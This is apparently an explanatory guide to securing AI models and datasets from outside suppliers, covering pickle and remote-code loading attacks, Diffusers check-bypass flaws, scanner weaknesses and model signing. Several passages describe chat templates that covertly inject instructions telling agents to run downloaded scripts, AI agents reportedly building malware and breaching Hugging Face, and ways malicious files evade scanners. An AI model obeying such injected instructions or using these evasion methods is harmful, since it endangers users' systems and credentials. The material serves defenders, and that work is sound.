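# Securing AI models and data obtained from outside suppliers

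## What does an organisation take in when it adopts an outside model or dataset?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers, called weights, and much less on instructions that a programmer wrote. Training software sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired answer, and adjusting the weights to shrink the gap. Training a large model from scratch costs so much that only a small number of organisations do it. Most others take a finished model from one of them, or a version that somebody else has altered, and build on that.

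*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) defines an AI system's supply chain as all the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves the system's parts, from the first collection of training data to the answer a user receives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance it shares with agencies of seven other countries, also counts hardware and outside services. An adopter sees very little of this directly. It has to decide whether to trust a web address, a folder of files or a spreadsheet of labels.

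### Routes of supply

An organisation takes in the least when it adopts a hosted model, because it gets only a connection to the supplier's servers. It sends requests and receives answers, while the weights stay with the supplier. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models work this way. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that users of such models cannot know the architecture or how the developer trained it. The supplier can also replace the model without telling anyone.

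An organisation that wants to run a model on its own machines downloads the weights. Well-known open-weight families include Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, and adopters usually get them from Hugging Face, which holds over 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets according to its *Hub documentation*. Having the weights fixes the version, since nobody outside can change a file on the adopter's own disk, but the adopter still learns little from them about how the model was made. Suppliers vary widely in how much they disclose about their data and methods, and only a few projects, such as OLMo and Apertus, publish both in full.

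Often the file on offer is a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives a working definition: a model is derived if it takes another model's weights and puts them through further training, quantisation or merging. Borrowing only the architecture or the code does not count. The main kinds work like this:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Sometimes the developer leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small separate file, an adapter, which works properly only with the exact base model it came from.
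- Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, with no new training at all.
- Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware.

Sources disagree about how much quantisation affects a model's predictions. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), says the lost precision is too small to cause wrong predictions. Cesarano and Monperrus, citing research on low-precision models, write that quantisation can measurably lower accuracy on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning or sit close to a decision boundary. Adopters should take the more cautious view and test a quantised model as a new model, even if it carries the old name.

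A derivative model can itself have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. In its snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's base model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. The other 128 all descend from two of those fine-tunes, so a flaw in one of the two could have reached dozens of models.

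Organisations buy data, download it or scrape it from the web. They may use it to fine-tune a model or to fill a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents that a system searches while it prepares an answer. A vendor may change how it cleans its records, or a website may change its contents, without changing the version number, so two downloads under the same name can differ.

Much training also needs human judgement, which an adopter can buy from a labelling contractor. The contractor's staff label each example with the right answer, or pick the better of two answers from a model. The quality of their judgements depends on the written instructions, who did the work and how the contractor settled disagreements. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that a labeller might mislabel examples on purpose, and that automatic labelling software might have a bug. Either way, the adopter receives a table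 of judgements, and any errors in it affect the weights of the models it is used to train.

### Inside a model repository

On a model hub, a model is a folder of files. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, is typical. The file sizes below come from *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Files*, a listing from PaddleNLP, a software toolkit that distributes the model.

| Part | File and size | What it does |
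|---|---|---|
| Weights | model.safetensors, 2.9 GB | Holds the learned numbers, in named blocks |
| Configuration | config.json, 654 bytes | Names the architecture and its dimensions |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json, 6.7 MB, with two smaller files | Cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number |
| Chat template | Inside tokenizer_config.json, 7.1 KB | Wraps each user message in a fixed text pattern |
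| Loading code | None here; Python files in some repositories | Builds the model when standard software cannot |
| Model card | README.md, 4.8 KB | Describes the model in the supplier's own words |

The weights make up more than 99% of the bytes, but they are useless alone because they don't specify the calculation to perform with them. The configuration gives the number of layers, their width and the name of the architecture. According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a technical blog post, even this does not fully define the model, and the rest is in program code. The code for common architectures is in a standard library that the adopter already has, but for unusual ones the supplier may put Python files in the repository, in which case the adopter's computer runs code from the supplier.

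The tokenizer has to match the weights exactly. If token number 500 stood for "dose" in training and stands for "door" now, the model will still produce text, but the text will be wrong.

An outside language model can come with a chat template, which people tend to overlook. Before the model receives a user's question, the template adds markers that show who is speaking, and often a standing instruction as well. For example, a configuration file on Hugging Face for SmolLM, a small model, inserts the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant named SmolLM, trained by Hugging Face", which the user never sees. Changing the template can change what the model does even when the weights stay the same, and suppliers do change templates. A record kept by the security company Palo Alto Networks shows at least three fixes to the chat template of Google's Gemma 4 after its release, all under the same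 model name. An adopter that requests a model only by name may therefore get different behaviour from what it tested. Hugging Face lets adopters request an exact version of a repository by its commit hash, a value that identifies one saved state of the files.

The model card is the main document most adopters read. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends that it cover performance, limitations and biases, but the supplier writes it and nobody has to verify it. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models they counted, with a median length of 238 words. They also found that a derivative model's card tends to be shorter than its parent's and is more often generated automatically.

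### Where ordinary software checks stop working

Security teams already know how to handle outside software. They can read the source code, keep every version, and compare hashes, which are short values computed from a file that change if any byte of the file changes. Open-source software also allows a stronger check called a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and the same tools gets the same program, bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how the Debian, Tails and NixOS projects have spent years working on reproducible builds. They did this because publishing source code does not protect users from a hacked build server unless outsiders can confirm that the program came from that source.

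A person can read a model's configuration, chat template and loading code and compare them line by line. A skilled engineer can also take an unfamiliar program apart and work out what it does, but no one can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights and predict its behaviour from them. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that people can understand a model only in part, by watching how it responds to a small fraction of all possible inputs.

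Rebuilding the model runs into trouble too. Training normally starts from random weights, and two honest runs with different random starts end at different weights that are equally valid. As *SciCheck* (2026) puts the problem, there is then no single correct result to compare with. Fixing the random start removes that difficulty and leaves another. Computers round after nearly every arithmetic step, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. Writing ⊕ for addition with rounding:

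(a ⊕ b) ⊕ c ≠ a ⊕ (b ⊕ c), in general.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds along the way. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different processors split it differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small discrepancies can accumulate over a whole run, so even a correct repeat may not match the original.

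Training can sometimes be reproduced exactly, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling it "inherently non-reproducible". Hatta cites earlier work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, and notes the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people overstate the problem. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), researchers trained small medical models twice on the same hardware and got matching hashes.

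The most ambitious exception is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that Donaghy and colleagues built at the company Gensyn. They fixed the order of every sum, so that an outsider can replay any single training step on ordinary hardware from several manufacturers and get identical bits. Training this way cost about five times as much as training with optimised standard software. Partly for that reason, they used a tenth as much training text as a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores worse on benchmarks. One machine cannot feasibly replay the full run, so the scheme needs many auditors who each check some of the steps. Exact repetition is therefore possible if the supplier plans for it from the start, pays for it and publishes all the data, but an organisation choosing a model today should assume that its supplier did none of this.

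### Four missing properties

Cesarano and Monperrus sort the practical consequences under four properties that AI systems lack and that well-run software projects largely have.

*Verifiability* means that anyone about to admit a model can establish, without trusting the producer, that it is what the producer claims. An attacker who takes over a developer's training machines could produce an altered model, which the developer's systems would then sign as usual. An outsider who repeated the training would get different weights, but this wouldn't prove tampering, because repeating an honest run also gives different weights. One proposal is for outsiders to repeat the steps that usually give the same output from the same input, such as preparing the data, packing the file and quantising, and compare hashes. Only the training itself would then have to rest on other evidence.

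*Versioning* lets an operator pin a whole system to a set of parts known to work together, and return to that set later. Package managers do this for software. No comparable tool raises an error when someone attaches an adapter to the wrong base model, or changes the model that encodes documents for search without rebuilding the search index. An operator that uses a hosted model can restore its own prompts and settings, but it cannot restore the model once the supplier has stopped serving it.

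*Observability* means that an operator can detect a change in behaviour and trace it to the part that changed. Ordinary software tends to produce an error message when it fails. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a document-search assistant whose answers get worse during a fortnight in which its operators rebuild the index, tighten a safety filter and edit the standing instructions. Response times look normal throughout, and no record links a bad answer to any of the three changes.

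*Traceability* means being able to list everything a model was made from and everything made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion image–text pairs that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could list all of those models, because no software linked them to the dataset.

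These arguments rest on examples, but the same authors also measured how much ordinary software surrounds a model. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, covering everything from data collection to serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 packages once indirect dependencies are included, about 392 million lines of code in total. For every line in the chosen projects, nearly four more arrive in packages that nobody chose directly. Dependencies are a practical risk. In early 2026, attackers exploited a compromised dependency to publish a release of LiteLLM, a package for calling AI models, that stole cloud credentials.

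The count illustrates scale and is not an average. A language model helped propose the candidate projects, but the count includes only those with documented production use. It omits indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, so the total is too low. But an adopter that only runs a downloaded model does not need the data-collection and training tools, and will install much less.

### Three separate questions

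Before it uses an outside model, an adopter needs to know three things, and the checks for them have little in common.

A matching hash confirms that a file is the one the supplier released, provided the reference value came from the supplier. This check detects only changes made after publication, a limit that the Australian Cyber Security Centre also notes for data.

Loading an outside file can be unsafe because some formats can carry code that runs as soon as a program opens them. For this reason, Chaudhuri and colleagues advise against pickle, a format built into the Python language, and recommend safetensors, the format in the table above. The risk is to the adopter's computer and doesn't depend on how good the model's answers are.

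Only testing gives evidence of whether a model behaves as claimed. In the *K2 Think Tech Report*, researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence claim that their derivative of a Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, matches or surpasses much larger models such as DeepSeek v3.1. An adopter could confirm that it had the right file and load it without harm, but neither step would help it check this claim.

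Suppose a hospital downloads a quantised (compressed) copy of a well-known model from a volunteer's account to help check drug doses. The download matches the hash the volunteer published, the weights are in safetensors format, the repository holds no Python files, and the model loads normally. The model card lists excellent arithmetic scores, but the volunteer copied them from the original model's card, and the compressed copy makes more mistakes. No attack is involved here. But the hash would also have matched, and the file would have loaded normally, if the volunteer had trained in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

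## How can loading a model run an attacker's code, and what prevents it?

Loading a model means reading its files and rebuilding the model in memory. With some file formats and settings, this also runs code that the supplier wrote. That code has the same access as the person or server that loaded the model, which on a company server can include cloud passwords and customer records. An attacker can put malicious code in the weights file, in Python files stored beside it, or in the chat template.

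### Pickle files

Many weights files use pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. A model in a running program is a nest of Python objects, and pickle can save nearly all of them at once, which is convenient for researchers. What it writes to disk is a series of instructions for rebuilding the objects. The loader carries them out in order:

1. It reads simple instructions, such as "take this number" or "combine the last three items into a list".
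2. When it reaches a more complicated object, the file gives the name of a Python function, and the loader imports that function.
3. The file supplies inputs, and the loader calls the function with them.
4. The loader puts the result in its place and moves on.

Legitimate files need steps 2 and 3, because rebuilding a block of weights requires a function call. But the basic pickle loader accepts any function named in the file, including one that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs during loading, before anyone queries the model. The loader can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

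Other tools use pickle internally without making it obvious. Joblib, a Python package that people often use to save smaller models, does this, and its documentation warns against loading files from untrusted sources. The Ultralytics software for finding objects in images also uses pickle.

### Python files in the repository

When a model needs Python code from its supplier, its configuration file names the code file, and the loading library downloads and runs it. In Transformers and Diffusers, Hugging Face's libraries for language models and image generators, the `trust_remote_code` setting controls this and is off by default. When it is on, the supplier's code can run before the library reads any weights.

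On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported an attack that used this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. A new Hugging Face account published what looked like a small Llama model, but the files held a program for stealing credentials. The configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files carried the same program, and the chat template held a third attempt. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model, but it could not identify the person directing the agent.

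Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, because the model had no pickle file for its pickle scanners to inspect. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

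Datasets can come with loading code too. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 used a malicious dataset to exploit a loader that ran remote code and a flaw in the handling of templates in the dataset's configuration.

No setting protects a user who runs a script from the repository by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that relied on people doing this.

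### Chat templates

The chat template is a small program written in Jinja. An attacker can try to break out of Jinja into the Python interpreter that runs it, and from there reach the operating system. Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment called a sandbox, which blocks the attempt in JFrog's first model. ThreatRoundup warns that servers that run templates with plain Jinja remain exposed.

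A chat template can also do harm without escaping its sandbox, by adding text that the model reads and the user never sees. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* demonstrated this with GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and the chat template into a single file for running models on personal computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Pillar Security also found that an attacker can make a repository's website display a clean template, so reading the template there is not enough.

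This attack appeared outside the laboratory in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes five malicious models he found for Malspark, a security research project. Two of them, from an account called Mir2k, contained a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last block of weights, where loading software never reads. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied that command into a terminal would have unpacked and started the hidden program.

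The other three models came from a second account and targeted AI agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The phrase was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so almost any conversation could set it off. Loading these five files is harmless in itself, because the attack needs a person who pastes the command or an agent with permission to use a terminal, but both are common.

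Mir2k first uploaded its models with clean templates, then added the malicious instruction a few days later, on 26 November. An adopter that checked a template on the first day and kept downloading the newest version would have received the malicious one. Pinning the download to the earlier commit hash would have kept out the instruction that starts the hidden program, though the program itself would still have been on disk.

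### What safer formats remove

A safetensors file has a header listing the shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format cannot name a function, so the loader has nothing to call. The loader also rejects a file unless the listed blocks exactly fill the space after the header. Düzgün points out that this prevents anyone from appending a hidden program, as in Mir2k, without causing an error. By contrast, GGUF software ignores extra bytes without warning.

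Adopters that have to open a pickle file can use weights-only loading. The `weights_only` setting in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, limits the loader to the functions and object types it needs to rebuild weights. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. The setting is on by default from version 2.6, and ThreatRoundup reports that it blocks both pickle files in JFrog's first model. However, it also rejects some harmless files, and a developer in a hurry can switch it off.

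Both measures deal only with the weights file. A repository can hold a harmless safetensors file alongside a malicious Python script or chat template. Neither measure removes a backdoor trained into the weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

### A check in the wrong place

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should stop a repository's Python files from running, but in Diffusers it did not always do so until May 2026. Researchers at Zafran Security found several ways around the setting and published them on 27 July. All of them exploit a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, an old type of security mistake.

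The Diffusers library loaded a model with two requests to Hugging Face. The first fetched the configuration file, which the library checked for custom code. If it found any that the user had not allowed, it stopped loading. The second request fetched the rest of the repository, and the library built the model from those files without checking again. An attacker could therefore get past the check if custom code was absent or unnoticed at the first request but present at the second.

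The flaws have three official identifiers:

- CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. If the configuration changed between the two requests, the library checked the old version and ran the new one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives the gap as about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, and the attack worked only on a first download. On a popular repository, some users would still fall into the gap.
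- CVE-2026-44827 needed no luck. Even when the user had asked for no custom code, the loading step looked for a Python file under a particular name, and the check did not cover that name.
- CVE-2026-44513 covers three more variants. In one of them the library skipped the check entirely when it loaded a model from a folder already on disk, so downloading first and loading later gave no protection.

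Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the custom code. Zafran had reported the first two on 19 March. It also reported a similar flaw in Transformers and said Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it.

The Hacker News says the flaws affect anyone who loads custom pipelines, meaning custom code for running the model, but Infosecurity Magazine describes CVE-2026-44827 as working even when the user requested none. Every adopter that uses Diffusers should therefore upgrade. Requesting an exact commit hash should have defeated the timing attack, because both requests would then have fetched the same saved state of the repository. It would not have helped against a malicious file already in that saved state. For anyone who cannot upgrade, the maintainers recommend searching a downloaded folder for unexpected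 Python files before loading it.

### How file scanners work

A scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face runs several on uploaded files and shows the results on its website. Scanners use three main methods, often in combination.

The simplest scanners check pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. They read a file's instructions without running them and flag any function on the list. This is fast enough for millions of files, but it misses dangerous functions that are not on the list and flags listed functions even when the file uses them harmlessly.

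Static analysis goes further and traces how data would move through the code, for example from a downloaded file to a function that runs commands. It can tell some harmless uses from harmful ones. But its rules describe known patterns (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*), so it tends to miss new ones.

The third method is to load the file on an isolated machine and watch whether it opens network connections or starts other programs. This can catch code that no rule describes, provided the code runs during the test. Malware can check for signs of a test machine and remain inactive if it finds them, and the program hidden in the Mir2k models made such checks. Running every file on a large hub would also be expensive and would mean executing a lot of untrusted code.

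All three methods depend on the scanner reading a file the same way as the software that later loads it. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers found two models on the hub containing malicious code that none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. Protect AI's scanner and the antivirus program ClamAV reported no problem, and a third tool, Picklescan, apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle. As in the Diffusers mistake, the check and the load worked from different views of the same file.

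Research by Liu and others for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, also showed that attackers can disguise malicious pickle files well enough to get past current scanners. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five models in the Malspark scan. That result comes from Düzgün, who also wrote gguf-radar, a free scanner for GGUF files that does look for hidden bytes and altered templates.

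These cases show that scanners miss malicious files, but they don't give an error rate. Measuring one requires running each scanner on a large set of files that people have already sorted by hand into malicious and harmless. Adopters should ask a scanner's vendor for the results of such a test, including how many malicious files the scanner missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. A count of "threats found" gives neither figure, because the scanner's own criteria determine what counts as a threat.

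### How common are malicious models?

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. Protect AI, a company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, had 16,977 flagged models in its database by January 2026. The Next Web (2026) gives an even larger figure from the same company. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports JFrog's count of one spam campaign, which falls between the lowest and highest of these figures.

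| Count | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Malicious GGUF repositories online on 26 November 2026 | Düzgün |
| 13 | One account's repositories on 24 November 2026: two malicious models, nine tests and two stores for stolen data | ThreatRoundup, from JFrog |
| 201 | Model repositories in one spam campaign, some with fake pages and some empty | TechRadar, from JFrog |
| 16,977 | Models with a flagged threat in Protect AI's database, January 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues |
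| 51,700 | Models with "unsafe or suspicious" issues, about 352,000 issues in all | The Next Web, from Protect AI |

Timing explains part of the disagreement. The Malspark scan could find only what was online on a single day. Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days earlier, and most of the spam campaign took place after the scan, on 29 and 30 November.

The definitions also differ. All five Malspark models are GGUF files with a poisoned template, and two have a program hidden after the weights. The result is best read as a count of those techniques and is weak evidence about malicious pickle files or Python scripts. Only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The rate among those is about one in 45,000.

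Protect AI's database covers three kinds of threat: code that runs when a file loads, unsafe operations that run when the model is in use, and backdoors in a model's architecture. The database can list a file because its format or contents could do harm, whatever its author intended. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is a tiny test model of Hugging Face's own, and YOLO11, a popular image model from Ultralytics' own account, is also flagged. Nguyen and colleagues do not separate models built to do harm from those that are merely unsafe in form, but these examples suggest that the second group is large.

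When malicious models are very rare, even an accurate scanner is likely to flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 3.27 million repositories are malicious, and that a scanner catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one harmless repository in 200. It would flag about 16,400 harmless repositories, so only about one flag in 170 would point to a malicious model.

The number of files scanned can be unclear. The Next Web reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models, while Nguyen and colleagues, citing Hugging Face, report four million scans across 1.4 million repositories.

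Download counts are also a poor guide to harm, because one person can download a file many times, and somebody who downloads it may never follow the malicious command. The five Malspark models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and Faisal reports 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them. Removal doesn't end the risk, because the file stays on the computers of people who already have it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama's library still offered a copy of one of the models. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, because its hash matched that of the known malicious file.

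### Flagged models in other people's software

A dangerous file on a hub harms nobody until somebody loads it. Nguyen, Le and Babar of Adelaide University therefore searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

The most closely traced model is a text classifier that judges whether a passage is positive or negative, with over 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. It appears in 449 code repositories and 82 public demonstration apps on Hugging Face, and other people have fine-tuned 24 derivatives from it, only four of which have moved to safetensors. Across the whole set, 136 flagged models had 419 derivatives, 43 of which were also flagged. Another 68 flagged models appeared in projects that publish software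 packages, mostly ready-to-run server images, so a model can end up in systems whose owners never chose it.

The researchers then examined how the code uses these models. They set aside test files and took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. Software turned each file into a graph showing how the model's name travels through the program, and a search algorithm picked out the structures that recurred. The results fell into four patterns:

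- The program passes the name straight to a loading function.
- It stores the name in a variable first and loads the model a few lines later.
- It passes the name through functions that the developers wrote themselves.
- It loads the model only if some condition holds.

None of the patterns contained a check of the model's hash or origin. Even the conditions in the last group covered only practical matters, such as which model to use or whether a copy was already on disk.

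This is good evidence that checking is not common practice, though it doesn't prove that nobody checks. The algorithm looks for structures that many projects share, so it would miss a single project that checks. A company might also verify a model before running the code that loads it, for example when it adds the model to an internal registry.

A program can contain a model's name without loading the dangerous file, so Nguyen and colleagues also compared loading calls with the specific flaw in each model. They identified 554 relevant calls in the most common libraries, and 553 met the conditions under which the flaw could do harm. Of those, 272 used functions that the researchers class as having no safeguard against malicious pickle files, and 261 left out or switched off an available safeguard. Another 20 involved unsafe operations in Keras and TensorFlow, two other model-building libraries.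 Separately, 48 calls turned on `trust_remote_code`.

The figure of 553 is probably too high as a count of exploitable programs. The researchers treat a PyTorch call that doesn't mention `weights_only` as unsafe, but from version 2.6 PyTorch applies that safeguard unless the developer turns it off. The danger therefore depends on which version each user has installed, and the source code often doesn't show that. The researchers say they ran none of the programs and confirmed no attacks. They also relied on Protect AI's automatic labels, so any false alarms in its database carry over into their totals. However, they missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs, which lowers the count.

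Ordinary software has tools that close this gap. Programs such as pip-audit and Dependabot warn developers when a project uses a package with a known flaw, and lockfiles record the hash of each approved package. The researchers found no equivalent that warns developers when they load a model that a scanner has flagged.

### Settings to enforce

Adopters can block most of these routes with existing settings. They should set these explicitly in their code, even where they are the default, because defaults differ between versions and a reviewer can quickly check an explicit setting.

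| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `use_safetensors=True` in Transformers and Diffusers | Stops with an error if there is no safetensors file, instead of falling back on pickle | Python files, chat templates, backdoors in the weights |
| PyTorch 2.6 or later with `weights_only=True` | Blocks unexpected function calls in pickle files | Other pickle loaders, such as Joblib |
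| `safe_mode=True` in Keras | Refuses to rebuild arbitrary code saved in a Keras model | TensorFlow's SavedModel format, which needs separate review |
| `trust_remote_code=False`, with Diffusers 0.38.0 or later | Keeps the repository's Python files from running | Scripts that staff run by hand |
| `revision` set to a full commit hash | Keeps later changes out | Anything harmful already in that version |
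| A chat template that the adopter has reviewed, run in a sandbox | Replaces the supplier's template | Bytes hidden elsewhere in a GGUF file |

Some models will not load under these rules. If only a pickle version exists, the adopter can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine and let other systems use only the converted copy. If a model needs its own Python code, someone should read that code, approve it for one commit hash, and read it again before any update. GGUF files also need a scan for trailing bytes, and llama.cpp has an option for supplying a separate template file.

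Leaving these safeguards to individual developers probably won't work, since many of the calls in the Adelaide study left one out. In the same study, projects built on very different libraries relied on the same few functions to download and load models, so an adopter can enforce the safeguards there. It can wrap those functions in its own, with the settings fixed and a list of approved commit hashes built in, and have its automated code checks reject any program that calls the originals directly.

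## What does a signature prove about a model?

A matching hash doesn't show who published a file, and in 2026 attackers repeatedly published malware under the names of well-known models.

### Impersonation

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May HiddenLayer found a fake at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The fake's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched it was named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which suggests a check for tampering.

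The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two formats that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and some digits. HiddenLayer also found six repositories on another account that had a script nearly identical to the fake's and names that suggested versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and other popular models.

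A larger campaign that autumn imitated Qwen2. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on seven accounts, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attackers published their own repositories under similar names and didn't alter any genuine Qwen repository, although the headline describes a mass substitution. They targeted people who run models on rented or company servers with `trust_remote_code` switched on.

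The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's scanners raised no alarm. After Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security warns that a download does not necessarily mean an infection, and estimates that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000.

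Comparing hashes would not have helped the victims, who needed a way to confirm the publisher.

### How model signing works

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from a hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the two belong together. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard way to do this for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. In its Sigstore version, which adds a public log, the process runs as follows:

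1. The supplier's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer.
2. It writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. It records the signature in a public log, to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove one.
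5. Before loading the model, the adopter's tool recomputes every hash, compares it with the manifest, and checks the signature against the signer that the adopter expects.

Signing the manifest protects the whole folder at once, including the chat template. An adopter should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, such as an extra Python script.

The signature covers nothing outside the folder. The script in the fake Privacy Filter read its command from a public web page, which let the attacker change what the script did without editing the repository. A signature on that repository would have remained valid after any such change.

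### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

With a long-lived key, the supplier creates one pair of keys and signs with it for years. The supplier has to keep the private key secret throughout, and adopters have to get the public key from a source they trust. A thief who copies the private key can sign malware until the supplier notices and persuades every adopter to stop accepting the key.

Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, removes the need to store a key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer, or the automated system that trains the model, first logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into the public log, so adopters can verify the model long after the certificate has expired, using proof that the log contains the entry.

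| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier must protect | The private key, for years | The account or system that logs in to sign |
| What the adopter must know | The right public key | The right identity and identity provider |
| How long a thief can sign | Until adopters stop accepting the key | Until the supplier regains control of the account |
| Public record of each signing | Only if the supplier arranges one | Yes |

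The log makes it visible when a rogue employee releases a model in the company's name, so somebody at the company has to watch it. Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop such releases, but it can't block them. Even so, most suppliers will find an account easier to protect and recover than a key. The OMS format accepts both methods, as well as private Sigstore servers for organisations that don't want to publish their signing activity.

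### One altered file

Suppose a supplier signs a small chat model and an adopter downloads it from a mirror site. An attacker who controls the mirror has added an instruction to the chat template in `tokenizer_config.json`. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 91c4… | 91c4… |
| config.json | 07be… | 07be… |
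| tokenizer.json | e52a… | e52a… |
| tokenizer_config.json | 3fd8… | b016… |

Verification fails on the last row, although the other three files are genuine. The attacker could write b016 into the manifest to make that row match, but then the supplier's signature on the manifest would be invalid.

The attacker could also sign the edited manifest under another identity. That signature would be mathematically valid, and the tool would reject it only if the adopter had specified whose signature to expect. The Sigstore version of the verification command therefore takes an identity and an identity provider, which the adopter should get from the supplier's website or contract, never from the download page. If OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter, an adopter that required OpenAI's identity would have rejected the fake, but one that accepted any valid signature could still have installed it.

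A signature on an old release also stays valid, so an attacker can pass off a genuine earlier version with a known flaw as the current one. Adopters therefore need to pin the version as well. Signing doesn't stop the signer from publishing malicious files, either. The Mir2k account that Düzgün investigated could have signed its clean templates and, a few days later, its malicious ones.

### When the hub itself is breached

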